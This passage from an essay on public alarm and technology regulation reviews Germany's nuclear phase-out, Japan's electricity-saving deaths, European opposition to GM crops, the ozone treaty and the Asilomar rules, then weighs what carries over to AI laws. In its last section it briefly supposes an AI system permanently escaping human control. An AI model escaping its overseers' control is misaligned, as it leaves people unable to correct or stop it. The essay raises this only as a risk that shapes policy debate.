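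Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everybody already knew coal was more harmful than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. That is a fair criticism of the study's scope, but this supposedly common knowledge had not affected the policy. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. The harm from a meltdown is easy to trace to a particular reactor, while one person's heart attack can't be traced to a particular coal plant.

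The policy also benefited the more harmful producers. Profits rose by 64% at hard coal plants and 17% at lignite plants. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil fuel plants, so they probably opposed the policy less. The policy's effect was similar to that of the penalty in the earlier game, where penalizing the careful laboratory increased the careless one's advantage.

### Japan turns down the air conditioning

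Japan had relied on nuclear power for about 30% of its electricity, but by May 2012 every reactor was offline. Power companies turned to expensive imported fuel, and prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used this difference to compare electricity use and deaths across regions. Where prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contained 28% of the population. If everyone else had responded in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

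*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that prices explain just 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The government had also asked people to save electricity, particularly by using less air conditioning, and set summer targets of up to 15%. In the areas around Tokyo and Tohoku, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. The paper compared regions with different targets and found that hot days killed more people where the targets were higher. It estimates that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues had found no increase in summer deaths, possibly because they looked only at the effect of prices.

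The two estimates shouldn't be added together, since both are attempts to explain deaths during the same fall in electricity use. Public fear also wasn't responsible for all of the deaths. According to He and Tanaka, the government first closed reactors in places with a high risk of earthquakes, which was reasonable after Fukushima, and suspended the others as public concern grew. It then chose to save electricity by discouraging air conditioning, but could have told old people to keep using it.

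### What the same fear did for reactor safety

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other event in history. The changes listed in the commission's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* include at least two government inspectors working at every plant, immediate notification of serious events, and an emergency centre staffed day and night.

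Public fear may have helped bring about the changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown and the officials who lie about it, had opened twelve days earlier. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that the accident opened the nuclear industry to public scrutiny and that some activist researchers later became regulators. But in its own accounts, the commission attributes the changes to the accident, and after a reactor meltdown engineers would have wanted changes even if the public had been calm.

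These measures made each reactor safer without replacing it with a coal plant. They also closely resemble current proposals for AI laboratories, such as resident evaluators and compulsory incident reports. Safety rules can still do harm if they make nuclear power so expensive that companies build coal plants instead. American utilities did cancel many planned reactors, partly because costs rose, but the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effects of high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand.

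### Modified crops in Europe

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying that beef was safe. The first large shipments of genetically modified soya arrived from the United States later that year. Europeans had no particular evidence that the soya was harmful, but the beef scandal had given them good reason to distrust officials who said it was safe.

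Some European opponents of genetically modified crops feared unknown effects on health, others the spread of new genes to wild plants, and others the power of Monsanto, the American company behind many of the seeds. No single test could have addressed all these concerns. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand foods, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban even approved crops from their own fields, and more than half have done so for at least part of their territory. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

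The evidence of harm from genetically modified crops has stayed weak. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe to eat than other food. The crops have caused some problems on farms, including weeds that survive the weedkillers sold with the crops. These problems justify regulating particular crops, but not keeping nearly all of them out.

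Estimates of what Europe gave up by growing few genetically modified crops depend on what its farmers would have planted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, modified crops raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less than the average. *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimated that wider planting in Europe could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5% of European agriculture's emissions. That estimate assumes that higher European yields would lead farmers elsewhere to clear less land, which is hard to check.

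Delays in approving genetically modified crops may have contributed to deaths in Africa, where some governments had to consider European customers. Wesseler and colleagues (2017) estimated that each year of delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. That range is wide, and European opinion was at most one cause of the delay.

Grace is right that people can hold back a technology without understanding it, but they held this one back very unevenly. Europe still imports huge amounts of soya for animal feed, most of it genetically modified, so Europeans eat meat from animals raised on crops that many of their own farmers are not allowed to grow. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. European opposition slowed planting and research in Europe, but most of the research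 it drove out could continue elsewhere.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in hairspray cans and refrigerators. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but they argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

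American shoppers were buying far fewer aerosols well before a federal ban on most CFC sprays took effect in 1978. Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and anyone could buy a roll-on deodorant or a pump instead. In 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays.

The boycott worked because the substitutes were cheap and did almost no damage to the ozone layer, so mr was close to zero. But shoppers could do little more, because they couldn't easily avoid the CFCs in refrigerators or the ones factories used to clean circuit boards. Those uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third.

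In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century. To compare chemicals, they gave each one an ozone depletion potential, which measures how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a common CFC. Halon 1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, has a value of 10, so giving up one tonne of it counts as much as giving up ten tonnes of CFC-11. Each country could choose the cuts that were cheapest for it, and everybody could check whether it had met its limit. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

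Companies had their own reasons to accept limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. American firms had already lost most of their spray can business, while European competitors had kept theirs, and a treaty would bind both. DuPont was also well placed to sell the replacements. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the limits, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. A United Nations scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by around 2040. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

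Public concern started the effort to protect the ozone layer, but the effort didn't depend on that concern throughout. Kuran and Sunstein noted that even in 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, Americans were more worried about waste sites than about ozone depletion. By then, scientists, officials and companies were doing most of the work. Some of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut those as well.

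### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, he and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work.

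About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They sorted genetic engineering experiments by how dangerous they might be, rather than trying to decide whether the whole field was good or bad, and matched each group with precautions. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. They also agreed to put off a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of containment.

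The loudest public alarm about recombinant DNA research came after scientists had written rules for it. In the summer of 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. At the city's request, a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied the question for several months. The panel recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in early 1977. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

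By 1978, tests were suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to survive in people or make them ill. The NIH began to relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA research that year, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

No known epidemic came from this research, but that may be because most of it was never very dangerous. If so, the rules prevented little harm and delayed some researchers by a few years. They were still sensible in 1975, when nobody knew how dangerous the research was, because they allowed safer experiments that would help to find out. Critics have complained that the scientists were writing rules for themselves and that the meeting left out biological weapons and most ethical questions. Leaving these out made agreement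 easier, but the rules then did nothing about people who wanted to cause harm.

### When alarm reached the right target

These cases differ more in what regulators could measure, what replaced the restricted activity, and how easily a rule could change than in how well informed the public was. The shoppers who gave up hairspray knew very little about chlorine chemistry, and the Germans who marched in 2011 cared a lot about the environment.

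| Case | What the rule depended on | What replaced the restricted activity | How the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors | Whether a plant was nuclear | Mostly coal, gas and imports | Back and forth with elections and accidents |
| Modified crops in Europe | How breeders had made the plant | Conventional crops, and imported feed | Very slowly |
| CFCs | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Other gases, pumps and roll-ons | Tightened as substitutes improved |
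| Recombinant DNA | The estimated risk of each experiment | The same research with more precautions | Relaxed within about three years |

Public alarm worked when scientists had already described how the harm would happen, so there was something definite to restrict. The rules for CFCs and recombinant DNA targeted specific dangers, while Germany's rules on nuclear power and Europe's rules on genetically modified crops covered whole categories of technology. Safe reactors were therefore treated the same as dangerous ones, and harmless crops faced the same opposition as risky ones.

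The choice of what replaces a technology seems to matter even more than an accurate measure of its risk. Measuring reactor risk perfectly would not have helped Germany much if it still burned coal to replace the lost nuclear power. Its government could have kept the reactors and closed coal plants first, but there was little public protest in favor of doing so.

Good rules also don't seem to need intense public fear. The ozone treaty was agreed when public concern was moderate, and the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA came before most people had heard of the subject. Strong fear may make a rule harder to correct. Relaxing a technical guideline on recombinant DNA in 1978 was much easier than telling German voters that the reactors they had marched against were fairly safe.

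### How far the comparison carries to AI

Four cases are too few to show how often alarm goes wrong, and these four are famous partly because they turned out so clearly well or badly. Choosing other cases would lead to a different conclusion. With asbestos and leaded petrol, for instance, the main mistake was that the public became worried decades too late. People may also have abandoned some technologies so early that nobody knows whether they would have done any harm.

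AI has no equivalent of ozone depletion potential. The closest measure is the computing power used to train a model, which the FRONTIER Act uses as its threshold, but that measures a model's size rather than its danger. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, whereas the computing power needed to match a given model falls as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 35% as much computing power after one year and an eighth as much after two.

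The cost-benefit calculation that counts against Germany's phase-out can't yet be done for AI. Jarvis and colleagues could draw on decades of reactor operation and an estimate of what Fukushima had cost, whereas researchers have never observed an AI catastrophe and disagree widely about how likely one is. Governments could also watch ozone levels fall and tighten the treaty in time. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, it would be too late to tighten the rules.

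It is also unclear what would replace a frontier model if it were restricted. The restriction could work like the ban on CFC sprays if customers turned to narrower tools that did the same jobs, but it would be more like replacing nuclear reactors with coal if the work passed to a less careful laboratory. Nobody knows m or r for AI, and both probably vary between restrictions.

Governments that signed the ozone treaty gave up some sales but did not expect this to weaken their countries, whereas many officials think that falling behind in AI would endanger theirs. The atomic bomb resembles AI more closely in that respect, and the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control failed. The biologists at Asilomar depended heavily on public grants, which the NIH could refuse to anyone who broke its guidelines. The leading AI laboratories get most of their money from investors and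 customers, so a government would need some other way to make them comply.
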